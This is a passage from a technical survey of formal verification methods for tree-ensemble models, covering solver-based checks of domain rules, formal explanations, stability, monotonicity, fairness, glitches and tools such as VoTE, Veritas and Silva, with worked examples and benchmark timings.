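Kumar describes the remaining violation as thin because the counterexample scored only +0.012. But a solver returns any violation, not necessarily the worst one. The counterexample had a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g. If the constraints work as intended, a steeper site with stronger shaking must score at least as high and may score much higher. For the unconstrained XGBoost model, the paper reports counterexamples to the groundwater rule with scores of +0.065, +1.405 and +2.31. To measure how badly a model breaks a rule, the verifier has to repeat the query with increasing score thresholds until the solver returns unsat.

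Testing the distance rule on a grid of 1.6 billion evenly spaced points took 184 seconds and found no violation, whereas the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The grid missed the violations because they lie between 2.500 and 2.505 km from an open face, and its points were about 17 metres apart. A tester with access to the trees could have done better by placing one point between each pair of neighbouring split thresholds. The model would apparently have satisfied the distance rule if the rule had started at 2.51 km. Kumar reports testing other cutoffs only for the groundwater rule, which the model broke at every depth from 3 to 6 m.

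Kumar claims to be the first to use SMT verification on geotechnical models, and nothing in the earlier work on tree ensembles contradicts that. The literature review includes a broader claim, that no study had yet checked domain-specific physical rules. This is true only if the rules must be physical, because Sato and colleagues had used the same solver seven years earlier to check a domain-specific rule about the living area and price of houses. Kumar cites their work, but for its violation ranges. The more original part of the earthquake study is that Kumar repeated the check after each change to the training, which showed that the obvious repair had not worked.

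### Explanations as proved rules

People can write rules by hand, but a program can also derive one from a single prediction. A formal explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever the other features are. If *S* is the set and *C* the classifier, the condition is

$$\forall x'\in X:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{j\in S} x'_j=x_j\Big)\ \Rightarrow\ C(x')=C(x)$$

An abductive explanation is an input-output rule whose region *A* fixes some features and leaves the rest free. The set of fixed features must be minimal, meaning that the rule no longer holds if any of them is freed. A different set with fewer features may still exist, but finding the smallest takes more computation.

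The usual algorithm starts with all features and tries to drop them one at a time. In the two-tree model, the input (9, 4) is accepted. With *x*₁ free, the solver finds a rejected input such as (3, 4), so *x*₁ must stay. With *x*₂ free and *x*₁ fixed at 9, the solver returns unsat, so *x*₂ can be dropped, which leaves the explanation "*x*₁ = 9". For the input (2, 4), neither feature can be dropped.

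*Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a boosted model with six trees that uses real flower measurements to classify an iris as *setosa* with a score of 0.723. With the petal length fixed at 1.4 cm, that score cannot change and the other two species can reach at most 0.641 and −0.416, so the petal length alone determines the class.

The standard guarantee covers only the predicted class, so the model's confidence can still change. For the actual flower, *setosa* leads the next species by 1.13, but the lead can shrink to 0.08 when the other measurements vary. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) addresses this limitation.

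For random forests, Izza and Marques-Silva proved that checking whether a given set of features is an explanation is DP-complete. This requires proving that the set is sufficient and finding, for each feature, a counterexample that shows it cannot be removed. Still, on trained forests of 100 trees with three to eight layers, their SAT-based program took less than a second per explanation on average for 29 of 32 datasets. It was faster than Anchor, a popular explainer that relies on sampling and gives no guarantees, on more than 96% of the 8,746 inputs.

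Boosted models are harder to check because their leaves have unequal weights. In *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022) compared class scores by solving an optimisation problem. A MaxSAT solver looks for an assignment that satisfies all the mandatory clauses and maximises the total weight of the optional clauses it satisfies. The mandatory clauses describe the trees and the fixed features, and the weights add up to a rival class's score minus the predicted class's score. If the maximum is negative for every rival class, the fixed features guarantee the prediction. The solver can stop as soon as it knows the sign of the maximum. This method matched or outperformed earlier explainers based on logical solvers, and Izza and colleagues report that their extended version often outperforms SMT.

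The most recent timings are from *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026). On 21 tabular datasets, the MaxSAT method took 0.72 seconds on average to explain an XGBoost model's prediction, and never more than 14 seconds. On MNIST, where the models had 10,000 to 15,000 paths, the average was 3,773 seconds, just over an hour.

Rounding all leaf values to one decimal place and using a SAT solver with weighted sums reduced the average time on MNIST to 144 seconds, and test accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. The guarantee then applies only to the rounded model, which should be the one deployed because its explanations may not be valid for the original, even though the two models are nearly equally accurate.

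Explanations also depend on the input range. The features an explanation leaves free may take any permitted value, including combinations that never occur, and one impossible counterexample is enough to keep a feature in the explanation. Fixing features at exact values can also make an explanation very narrow. For example, a rule about a petal length of exactly 1.4 cm doesn't cover a flower with a petal length of 1.5 cm. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, by Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, replaces each value with an interval, so the explanation covers a box of inputs that are all guaranteed to get the same class.

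An explanation describes how a model behaves but doesn't establish whether that behaviour is correct. Kumar shows this with SHAP, a widely used method that divides a score among the features. At one site with groundwater at 5.65 m, the XGBoost model predicted spreading with 91% confidence, which violated the groundwater rule. SHAP attributed the prediction mainly to the short distance to an open face and ranked groundwater last, so an engineer could read the explanation and find the prediction reasonable. The ranking may well be accurate, because the model's fault was that it hardly used the groundwater depth there.

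### Who writes the rules

In deductive verification of ordinary software, as Urban and Miné describe it, the user supplies a formal specification along with the program. A learned model has no full specification, because people train models on tasks they cannot write down completely. They can write down a few partial rules, and somebody has to choose the numbers in them.

Sato and colleagues based their rules on common-sense expectations about prices. Kumar started from engineering research suggesting that liquefaction has a negligible effect at the surface when the groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 m, then added a margin. The distance rule comes partly from the Christchurch earthquake. Its 2.5 km threshold exceeds the farthest spreading documented there, and its 0.35 g threshold is just below 0.37 g, the weakest shaking with confirmed spreading. Kumar says engineers elsewhere should set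 their own thresholds.

The training data can hardly confirm such a rule. The distance rule's region makes up about 2% of the volume of the input range but contains only four sites. None of them spread, but even if half of all such sites did, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of seeing no spreading at four sites. The rule is based on what engineers know about soil, so a counterexample shows that the model's prediction conflicts with their knowledge, but the data cannot show which is right.

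The importance of a counterexample in an empty region depends first on whether the input could occur. One of the boxes for the house-price rule includes houses with a living area of 7,110, a ground floor of 290 and no basement, which would need about 25 storeys. Such a case is a reason to tighten the input range, for example by requiring that the living area is at most three times the ground floor plus the basement. This condition is linear, so an SMT solver can handle it directly.

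The earthquake counterexample, by contrast, is a nearly flat site 2.5 km from a river. Such sites are ordinary, and somebody may well need a prediction for one. The model has almost no data on them, so even a correct prediction would be partly luck. Engineers could collect more data, override the model for such sites or decline to use it there.

Sato and colleagues point out that retraining on the counterexamples can change the whole model and introduce new faults elsewhere, so every rule needs checking again after each retraining, including those the old model satisfied.

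## Properties that compare several inputs

Some properties compare the model's predictions on two inputs, so the solver has to search for a pair that violates them. One example is monotonicity, such as the rule that a larger house is never priced below an otherwise identical smaller one. Others are global stability, which is stability over the whole input range, and individual fairness, under which two people who differ only in a protected feature such as gender get the same prediction.

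### Two copies of the model in one formula

In a local stability check, the verifier knows the original input and can compute its class before calling the solver. Only the changed input is unknown, so one copy of the trees is enough. In a global check both inputs are unknown, and the formula has to compute a score for each. The verifier therefore writes the model's formula twice, with separate variables for the features, tree outputs and scores, and adds conditions that link the copies. For global stability with two classes, the query is

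$$F_M(x,s)\ \wedge\ F_M(x',s')\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_i |x_i-x'_i|\le\varepsilon\ \wedge\ s>0\ \wedge\ s'\le 0$$

A formula that compares two inputs is about twice as long as a formula for one, but the number of leaf combinations is squared. For 100 trees with five layers, the upper limit rises from 2⁵⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The verifier also can't rule out leaves for being too far from the input, as VeriGB did to keep its queries manageable, because the input could be anywhere.

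### Why literal global stability fails, and three repairs

If inputs can vary continuously, literal global stability fails for every classifier that uses both classes, however well it is trained and however small ε is. If we move in a straight line from an accepted input to a rejected one in steps no longer than ε, the class must change during some step. In the two-tree model, for example, (2.99, 4) scores +1 and (3, 4) scores −3. The argument fails only if the features take discrete values, such as whole numbers, and ε is smaller than the gap between neighboring values.

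One fix is to count a pair as a violation only if its scores are far apart. Naik and colleagues require a minimum gap between the scores. Ahmad and colleagues require both predictions to be confident, with one probability at least 0.5 + *p* and the other at most 0.5 − *p*.

Another repair is to add a confidence threshold κ. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) adopts this from work on neural networks. The property then covers only inputs *x* that the model classifies with confidence above κ, while the changed input may have any confidence. This suits neural networks because their scores change continuously, so a confident input is always some distance from the decision boundary. But a tree ensemble's score can jump from one confident prediction to the opposite one. The two-tree model rejects (3, 4) with 95% confidence and accepts (2.99,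 4), so it fails even with κ = 0.9. A tree ensemble can pass only if it has a band of low-confidence boxes, at least ε wide, next to every boundary.

The third repair lets only a few chosen features change and holds all others fixed. The walk from an accepted to a rejected input is then usually impossible, and a model that never tests the chosen features passes automatically. Individual fairness takes this form, and its chosen features are the protected ones. Ahmad and colleagues note that it is one of many competing definitions of fairness. It also misses indirect use of a protected feature. For example, a widely used census dataset has one column for sex and another for family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife", and a model that ignores the first column but uses the second passes the test.

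*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines a classifier as stable in a feature if changing that feature alone moves the score by at most a constant *c*, whatever values the other features have. The two-tree model is stable in *x*₂ with *c* = 3 and in *x*₁ with *c* = 4. Stability is useful against spammers, for example, who can easily alter some features of an account but not others. Chen, Wang and colleagues enforce it during training. A verifier searches the current model for a violation, and each counterexample becomes a constraint on the next round of training, until the verifier finds none.

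### Monotonicity, proved in 480 seconds and in 0.6

Kumar's fourth earthquake rule is that stronger shaking must never lower the score of an otherwise identical site. The query gives two copies of the model the same groundwater depth, distance and slope, but stronger shaking in the second, and checks whether the second score can be lower. For the ordinary XGBoost model, the solver found a violation within a second. At one site, raising the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the score by 0.15. For the model with monotone constraints, the solver returned unsat after 480 seconds.

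Kumar then proved the same fact in 0.6 seconds by checking the 100 trees one at a time. If no tree's output falls as the shaking increases, the sum cannot fall either. Each query compares at most 32 leaves with 32 others, so the solver does not have to search combinations across trees.

The shortcut can fail to prove that a monotone model is monotone. Suppose one tree outputs 0 if *x*₁ is below 3 and 2 otherwise, while another outputs 1 if *x*₁ is below 3 and 0 otherwise. Their sum rises from 1 to 2, so the model is monotonically increasing in *x*₁, even though the second tree's output falls. Ordinary boosting can easily produce such trees, since each new tree corrects the earlier ones. The shortcut therefore works best on models trained with monotone constraints, which XGBoost enforces within each tree. If any tree fails the test, the verifier must still run the two-copy query to check whether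 the whole model is monotone.

This affects one of Kumar's own results. The explainable boosting machine's table for shaking falls at 272 places, which Kumar counts as a violation. The falls alone don't prove a violation, because the tables for pairs of features also depend on shaking and could offset them. But Kumar's conclusion still holds, because the unconstrained machines also violated the rule on 116 of 120 sampled site profiles.

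Across 33 models, the unconstrained ones were 74% to 84% accurate and the constrained ones 67% to 71%. So large a loss of accuracy is surprising, because the constraint is physically correct. One possible reason is that all the data come from a single earthquake, in which the strength of the shaking correlates with location and soil, and the unconstrained models use it as a proxy for them.

### Sensitivity to chosen features

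A model is sensitive to a set of features if changing only those features can flip its decision. Ahmad and colleagues proved that deciding whether a model is sensitive is NP-hard, even for a single feature and trees with three layers. From a 3-SAT formula and a new variable *v*, they build an ensemble that accepts an input exactly when the formula and *v* are both true. Flipping *v* can change the decision exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, so testing for sensitivity to *v* is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT.

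*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta et al., 2026) extends this hardness result to trees with a single test. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, each number gets a tree that adds it to the score if its own yes-or-no feature is on. One more tree, for the feature *f*, adds −11.5 if *f* is off and −10.5 if it is on. Flipping *f* changes the sign of the score only if the other trees contribute exactly 11, as they do when only the features for 3 and 8 are on. The problem is hard because the other trees must add up to an exact total, whereas the highest score of such an ensemble is easy to find. The single-test case becomes easy if the number of features held fixed is limited.

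In practice, the time depends heavily on the encoding. Ahmad and colleagues checked each feature separately with *p* = 0.15 and a limit of one hour. On the smallest models, with four trees, their pseudo-Boolean encoding and an SMT encoding took the same time, just under 3 seconds. The difference grew with the size of the model:

| Model | Trees | Layers | Features | Pseudo-Boolean, average | SMT, average |
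|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 s | 57 s |
| Handwritten digits, two classes | 50 | 6 | 784 | 15 s | timeout |
| Random data | 200 | 6 | 10 | 16 s | timeout |
| IJCNN benchmark | 60 | 8 | 23 | 331 s, some timeouts | timeout |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 100 | 8 | 28 | 1,188 s, some timeouts | timeout |

The 200-tree model was much quicker to check than the 60-tree one. However, it had shallower trees and fewer features, and was trained on randomly generated data, so its checking time is weak evidence of how quickly real models of that size can be checked.

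### Looking for realistic pairs

When both inputs are unconstrained, a solver often returns strange ones. Varshney and colleagues show a pair of images that a digit classifier labels 3 and 8, although both are shapeless blobs. In a second pair, both images look like a 3, but changing 20 pixels makes the model confidently predict 8. Unlike the first pair, this one points to a fault that a user might encounter.

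Two methods search for pairs of inputs that violate a property and resemble the data. The first multiplies together the frequencies of each candidate's feature values in the data and searches for the pair with the highest product. This treats the features as independent, so a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment can score well because each value is common on its own. The second method excludes regions of the input space that contain little data, which can rule out such combinations. If this search finds nothing, the proof covers only the remaining regions.

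Searching for the best pair requires an objective to maximise, which is hard to add to the pseudo-Boolean encoding, so Varshney and colleagues switched to MILP. A standard MILP encoding was slower than the pseudo-Boolean method, but after several improvements their tool, SViM, was about ten times faster than earlier methods and handled ensembles of up to 800 trees with eight layers. They tested it on 36 ensembles from 18 datasets, including models with more than two classes, which earlier sensitivity tools did not support.

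### Glitches

Suppose a university's model rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts an otherwise identical applicant with 8.65. Chandra and colleagues call this a glitch. It involves three inputs, *x*⁻, *x* and *x*⁺, that differ in a single feature *i*, with *x* in the middle. The output falls and then rises again, or rises and then falls. The glitch's magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs:

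$$\frac{\min\big(|s(x)-s(x^-)|,\ |s(x)-s(x^+)|\big)}{x_i^+-x_i^-}$$

The two-tree model has a glitch along *x*₁ when *x*₂ is fixed at 4. Its score is +1 for *x*₁ < 3, −3 for 3 ≤ *x*₁ < 4, and +1 for *x*₁ ≥ 4, so as *x*₁ increases the model accepts, rejects, then accepts again. For the points *x*₁ = 2.9, 3.5 and 4, both jumps in score are 4 and the outer points are 1.1 apart, so the glitch has a magnitude of 4/1.1, or about 3.6.

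The definition of a glitch is meant to separate faults from legitimate behaviour. Any cut-off grade violates global stability but causes no glitch. A medical risk that is high at both very low and very high body temperatures isn't monotone, but the glitch has a small magnitude because the two extremes are far apart. Chandra and colleagues tested the definition by comparing violations of local stability with the training data. They counted a violation as expected if the data near it contained both labels. For one digit model, all 784 violations were expected, and the glitch search found none. For a 60-tree model trained on the IJCNN data, 35 of 258 violations were expected and 137 were not, while the search found 34 glitches. A glitch search therefore raises fewer false alarms, but it can miss many of the violations that the training data do not explain.

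The most striking example comes from a model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant. As a measure of dents in the cell outlines rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, the predicted probability falls from 80% to 29% and then rises to 71%. Three oncologists confirmed that this is an anomaly. But the solver also set another feature, a standard error, to −0.6. A standard error cannot be negative, so no real patient could have these exact values.

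Finding a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT that uses two trees for each clause. Each tree outputs 1 if it is switched on and its clause is true, and 0 otherwise. A control feature switches on the first tree of every pair when it is low, the second when it is high, and neither in between. As the control feature rises, the score goes from the number of true clauses to 0 and back. The glitch is as large as possible only if every clause can be true at once.

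The formula needs three copies of the model. All features except *i* must be equal in the three copies, feature *i* must increase from one copy to the next, and the middle input must get a different class from the outer two. Chandra and colleagues wrote this as an SMT formula for Z3 and as a MILP problem for Gurobi, a commercial solver. They then searched 15 models for glitches one feature at a time, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per query. The table shows six of the models, and the average times exclude timeouts.

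| Trees | Layers | Features | MILP (Gurobi) | SMT (Z3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 8 | 0.8 s | 1,149 s |
| 60 | 3 | 22 | 1 s | 718 s |
| 100 | 8 | 99 | 393 s | none solved |
| 302 | 8 | 16 | 805 s | none solved |
| 500 | 5 | 21 | 585 s | none solved |
| 1,000 | 4 | 357 | 216 s | none solved |

Across all 15 models, Gurobi answered all but 24 of about 1,060 queries, while Z3 answered 52, and none on ten of the models. A likely reason is that the sum of the tree outputs, the hard part for an SMT solver, now appears three times, and MILP solvers specialise in such constraints. Gurobi also normally uses several processor cores and Z3 only one, but that cannot explain a factor of 700 or more.

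Chandra and colleagues say their tool, Vikriti, handles models with up to 1,000 trees, eight layers and hundreds of features, but no single model combined all three. The 1,000-tree models had four or five layers, and the largest model with eight layers had 302 trees. Finding a model's largest glitch is harder than finding any glitch. When searching for the largest, Gurobi ran out of time on five of the 15 models, although it still returned the largest glitch it had found.

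### Counting violations

A single counterexample shows that a model is sensitive, but not how widespread the sensitivity is across inputs. Two recent tools measure this.

XCount, which Naik and colleagues presented at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2026, counts the sensitive cells in the grid formed by the thresholds of all the trees. A cell is sensitive if another cell differs from it only in the chosen features, is at most a set number of thresholds away, and has a score that differs by more than a set gap. The two-tree model has two thresholds on *x*₁ and one on *x*₂, so it has six cells. If *x*₂ is the chosen feature and the gap is 2.5, two of them are sensitive, because crossing *x*₂ = 5 changes the score from +1 to −2 when *x*₁ is below 3. For other values of *x*₁, it doesn't change the score.

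For a larger model, XCount goes through the pairs of ranges between which the chosen features could move. For each pair, it removes the unreachable branches, builds a decision diagram of the difference between the two scores and counts the solutions. Adding these counts would overcount the sensitive cells, because the same cell can appear under several pairs. XCount instead keeps a random sample of the cells, removes duplicates and estimates the total from the size of the sample. The user chooses the accuracy, and with the paper's settings the estimate has at least a 90% probability of being within 10% of the true count.

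Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using 10 to 100 trees of three to six layers and a 30-minute limit. XCount solved 1,552 problems, while two general-purpose counting programs solved 721 and 579, and a single decision diagram for the whole ensemble solved 153. Where an exact count was available, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of it. The success rate fell below half once a model had more than about 400 thresholds, a number that a few dozen deep trees can easily exceed.

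They also used XCount to test whether regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, makes models less sensitive. On census data, stronger regularisation reduced the number of sensitive cells while accuracy stayed about the same. To compare the models fairly, they divided the input space along the thresholds of all the models together. Otherwise, a model with more thresholds could have had a higher count just because it had more cells.

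However, XCount counts small and large cells equally, so a share of cells can differ from the share of inputs they contain. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could limit sensitivity to 1% of the input space and use XCount to check this, but 1% of the cells could contain most of the applicants or none of them.

Zhao and colleagues' tool BoxQTE measures volume instead. Among the inputs that the model classifies with confidence above κ, it calculates the share for which no permitted change flips the decision. If both features in the two-tree model run from 0 to 10, changing *x*₂ can flip the decision on 30% of the input space, so the result is 70% when κ is 0.5. If *x*₁ ran to 100, the result would be 97%, although two of the six cells would still be sensitive. Like a proof, the figure depends on the chosen input range. It also weights every part of the range equally, regardless of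 how many people fall in it.

BoxQTE uses Z3 to find a confident box and then, with the two-copy formula, to find every box of the opposite class that a permitted change can reach. After each answer, it adds a condition that excludes the box just found and runs the solver again. If it stops early, it still gives guaranteed bounds on the share of confident inputs that are fair. Suppose it has found 20% of the input space to be below the confidence threshold and has fully checked another 50%, of which a tenth is unfair. The fair share is then between 45/80 (56%), if the remaining 30% is all confident and unfair, and 75/80 (94%), if it is all confident and fair.

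Zhao and colleagues ran 25 tests on five datasets, using models of 50 three-layer trees. BoxQTE computed the exact share in every test, in 131 seconds on average. A method adapted from neural networks, which repeatedly splits the input space and checks each part, finished five to nine tests within ten minutes, depending on how it chose the splits. In a model that predicts whether a bank's clients will accept an offer, changing only the client's age could flip the decision on 8.2% of the input space. In a model that predicts income, changing race or gender never flipped the decision. The proof took less than 0.1 seconds, probably because the trees never tested either feature.

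Once BoxQTE has mapped the unfair regions, drawing examples from them is easy. In a credit model, changing the applicant's age could flip the decision on only 0.04% of the input space, yet BoxQTE produced almost a million different examples in 32 seconds. The best of four testing programs found 1,930 in an hour. Larger models will be much harder, because the number of pairs of boxes grows exponentially with the number of trees, and boosted models in use usually have more than three layers.

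## Exact and approximate methods built for trees

An SMT solver could also handle trees that cut the input space along slanted lines, but this generality makes it slower. In ordinary trees, every leaf corresponds to a box, and if every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a common region. Chen and colleagues prove this one feature at a time. For example, the intervals from 1 to 5, 3 to 8 and 4 to 9 all overlap each other. The last one to begin starts at 4, and since the other two overlap it, both must end after 4. All three therefore share the stretch from 4 to 5. Slanted regions lack this property, because three long strips can cross in pairs around an empty triangle.

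A program can therefore check whether a combination of leaves is feasible by comparing the leaves two at a time. It can also store an unfinished combination as a single box, with two numbers per feature, and look up which leaves of the remaining trees overlap it. A general solver instead works with many separate true-or-false conditions.

### A quick bound that is often too loose

The simplest method adds up the largest leaf value in each tree. It visits every leaf once and gives an upper bound on the model's total. For the two-tree model, the bound is 2 + 3 = 5, while the true maximum is 1. The total therefore never exceeds 2, but this bound cannot prove it because it ignores the fact that no input can reach both of the largest leaves.

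Most of the methods below start from this bound and differ in how they tighten it.

### The nearest input that changes the class

Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP method finds the input nearest to the original that the model classifies differently. It uses a 0-or-1 variable for each threshold and a variable for each leaf. Linear constraints keep the threshold variables consistent with the order of the thresholds, select one leaf per tree and require the sum of the selected leaves' values to be on the other side of the cut-off. The solver minimises the distance from the original input under these constraints.

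For the input (2, 4), the nearest rejected inputs are (3, 4) and (2, 5), both at a distance of 1. This distance is enough to determine stability at any ε, whereas VeriGB needs a new query for each value.

A MILP solver typically starts with the linear relaxation, an easier problem in which the 0-or-1 variables may take fractional values, and then forces them to 0 or 1 step by step. In the example, the relaxation can set the variables for *x*₁ < 3 and *x*₂ < 5 to 6/7 each. Tree 1 then outputs 5/7 of its +2 leaf plus 1/7 of each other leaf, which comes to 1. Tree 2 contributes −1, so the total is zero and the model rejects. The relaxation counts this as a change of 1/7, so it guarantees stability only up to that distance, although the true distance is 1.

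The gap is similar on trained models. On nine boosted models that Chen and colleagues tested, the relaxation guaranteed between 13% and 31% of the true distance on average. It also saved little time on the largest model, where it took 50 minutes per input and the exact method took 68.

### Cliques of overlapping boxes

Chen and colleagues turn the stability question into a graph problem. Each leaf that a permitted input can reach becomes a point, and a line connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. A feasible combination is then a clique (a set of points that are all connected to one another) with one leaf from each tree. The two-tree model has five leaves and four lines, with one line for each of its boxes.

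Listing every clique takes too long for a large ensemble, so the method works in levels. It divides the trees into small groups, typically of two to four, and lists the feasible combinations within each group. Each combination is again a box with a fixed total, so the method can treat the group as one larger tree. It then adds up the largest values of these merged trees to get an upper bound. Merging the two example trees gives totals of 1, −2, −3 and 1, which lowers the bound from 5 to the exact maximum of 1.

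Merging 300 trees in groups of four leaves 75 merged trees after the first level, then 19, 5, 2 and 1. Each level tightens the bound, and the last makes it exact, but the later levels usually require too much computation. The bound is valid at every level, so the program can stop at any of them. To find how far an input can move safely, the program repeats the calculation for ten values of ε, raising it after a proof and lowering it after a failure.

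The table shows the average time per input for some of the ordinary boosted models. The last column compares the distance that the clique method guarantees with the exact distance from MILP.

| Model | Trees | Layers | MILP | Clique method | Guaranteed share of exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 86% |
| IJCNN benchmark | 60 | 8 | 4.64 s | 0.101 s | 87% |
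| Web spam | 100 | 8 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s | 66% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 23.0 s | 0.585 s | 81% |
| MNIST, ten digits | 200 | 8 | 367 s | 5.14 s | 100% |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 300 | 8 | 68 min | 1.29 s | 79% |

The clique method is much faster than MILP, but when stopped early it returns only a safe distance, while MILP returns the exact distance and a counterexample. For the last two rows, MILP was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on 50 inputs instead of 500. They did not include an SMT solver in the comparison.

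If the bound stays above the cut-off, the answer is "don't know", because the cause could be either a real counterexample or a loose bound. Devos and colleagues add that the levels are too coarse. The work grows so quickly from one level to the next that the program often stalls after a few levels, and much of the merging doesn't improve the bound.

The clique method also works for permitted regions other than a small box around an input. Chen and colleagues let one pixel in an image of a digit take any value while the others stayed fixed, to identify pixels that could not affect the prediction on their own.

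### Walking through the feasible combinations

VoTE builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time. It starts with a box containing all permitted inputs and a total of zero. It follows one path to a leaf of the first tree, narrows the box to the inputs that take that path, and adds the leaf's value to the total. It then does the same in the next tree, starting from the narrowed box. If a test leaves the box empty, VoTE backtracks, so it never completes an impossible combination. After the last tree, a separate property checker compares the final box and its exact total with the requirement. If the check fails, every input in the box is a counterexample.

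At each test, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's tool VoTE first explores the side that contains less of the current box, because empty boxes tend to turn up sooner there. On digit models, this made VoTE about 5 to 12 times faster than always exploring the left side first.

Random forests took longer to check than boosted models with the same number of trees and the same maximum depth. For 25 trees of ten layers, checking the collision test set took 286 seconds for a forest and 69 seconds for a boosted model. For the digits test set, the times were 1,217 and 82 seconds. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that the boosted models divided the collision data's input space into far fewer regions, which could explain the difference.

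The training software may be part of the reason. They trained the boosted models with CatBoost, which by default uses the same test across an entire layer of a tree. A ten-layer CatBoost tree has ten different tests, while a ten-layer tree from scikit-learn, which they used for the forests, can have 1,023. The gap may therefore be smaller for boosted models from other libraries.

VoTE depends on trees testing the same features, since their leaves can conflict only when they do. As the ensemble got larger, the number of regions grew more slowly on the collision data, which has six features, but kept growing exponentially on MNIST, which has 784 pixels. VoTE could list every region for up to four trees of ten layers, but had not finished for five trees after 72 hours.

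Because of this limit, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani could not always prove even the trivial property that every predicted probability lies between 0 and 1. The quick bound proved it for all the forests in a fraction of a second, because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 stays in that range. For boosted models, softmax guarantees the property by construction, so no search is needed. But the quick bound was too loose to prove it, and the full search took up to 8,750 seconds on the collision data and was infeasible on digits.

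Their formula for the quick bound also wrongly treats the softmax of the classes' highest possible scores as upper limits on their probabilities. If two classes can each score between 0 and 1, the formula gives both a limit of 0.5, but scores of 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.73. The tool evidently calculates a wider range, because this formula could never give a result outside 0 to 1. A verifier avoids the problem by bounding the difference between two scores.

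*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes a later version of VoTE that combines the quick bound with the search. The program computes the range of totals still possible in the current box, and the property checker returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure". The program splits the box along another tree's leaves only if the result is "unsure".

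For "the total never exceeds 2", the example starts with a range of −3 to 5, so the first check returns "unsure". Splitting along tree 1 gives three boxes, with totals of exactly 1, exactly −2, and between −3 and 1. All three pass, so the property is proved without splitting along tree 2. The program follows one branch at a time, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of trees, and several processors can check different parts of the input range.

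### Searching for the highest total first

Veritas, Devos and colleagues' successor to their SMT method, looks for the highest total that the model can reach. It also adds one leaf per tree, but chooses which unfinished combination to extend by an optimistic estimate:

$$f(s)=g(s)+h(s)$$

Here *g* is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. For each remaining tree, *h* adds the largest value of any leaf that overlaps the current box. This search is a version of A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm.

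The estimate for the empty combination in the two-tree model is 5. Choosing the +2 leaf of tree 1 limits tree 2 to −1, so the estimate becomes 1. The estimate is −2 for the −1 leaf and −2 + 3 = 1 for the −2 leaf. No total can exceed the highest open estimate, so this single step lowers the upper bound from 5 to 1, which proves that the total never exceeds 2. In the next step, Veritas finds a complete combination with a total of 1, which is the exact maximum.

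On a large ensemble, the search may spend a long time on promising but unfinished combinations. To favour combinations that are nearly complete, Veritas can multiply *h* by a factor below 1. The first combination it completes corresponds to a real input, whose score is a lower bound on the maximum. Veritas then raises the factor towards 1 and continues. If it has to stop early, the user has an upper bound, a lower bound and an example. To verify a rule such as "the score stays below 3", it can stop as soon as the upper bound falls below 3 or the lower bound reaches 3.

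The same search can compare two inputs by adding leaves to each in turn and maximising the difference between their scores. In Devos and colleagues' experiments, Veritas found exact answers more often than the previous best methods, gave tighter bounds when it could not find them, and was faster by orders of magnitude. Its weak point, as with A* in general, is memory use, because it has to store every open combination and an enormous number may have nearly equal estimates.

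### Abstract interpretation with boxes

Abstract interpretation analyses a program by running it on sets of inputs instead of single ones. It replaces each set with a simpler one that contains it, such as an interval. Anything it proves is therefore true of the program, but the added values can cause false alarms. The method dates from the late 1970s, and Urban and Miné describe how aircraft manufacturers use Astrée, a tool based on it, to check C programs of a few million lines.

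Ranzato and Zanella's tool Silva applies this technique to tree ensembles. According to *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, Silva encloses the permitted inputs in a box and finds the leaves of each tree that the box can reach. It then treats the ensemble as one tall tree in which every leaf of one tree becomes the root of the next. That tree would be far too large to write down, so Silva explores it selectively.

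Boxes suit trees because a threshold test splits a box exactly into two smaller boxes. Silva can therefore settle every case if the permitted region is itself a box. Other regions can cause false alarms. In the two-tree model, suppose the input is (3.3, 5.5), which the model rejects, and the changes to the two features may add up to at most 0.6. The smallest total change that reaches an accepting box is raising *x*₁ by 0.7, which exceeds the limit, so the model is stable. But the enclosing box lets each feature change by 0.6 and therefore contains (2.9, 4.9), which the model accepts, so a tool that checked only the box would raise a false alarm.

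Silva and the later VoTE both split boxes until the answer is clear. Urban and Miné report that Silva is generally faster, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani object that the comparison used different models and time limits. To run both tools on the same models, they wrote a converter and checked it by converting each model back. They also found that Silva stored leaf values as 32-bit integers and VoTE as 64-bit floating-point numbers, and they had to remove this difference so that both tools checked the same thing.

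### Where SMT solvers appear in the comparisons

Devos and colleagues also ran the clique method on the 2,250 digit queries that their SMT method had answered. Whenever no counterexample existed, the SMT method proved it, while the clique method failed to do so in 5.7% of cases. They give no running times for the clique method, so the experiment doesn't show how much time it saves.

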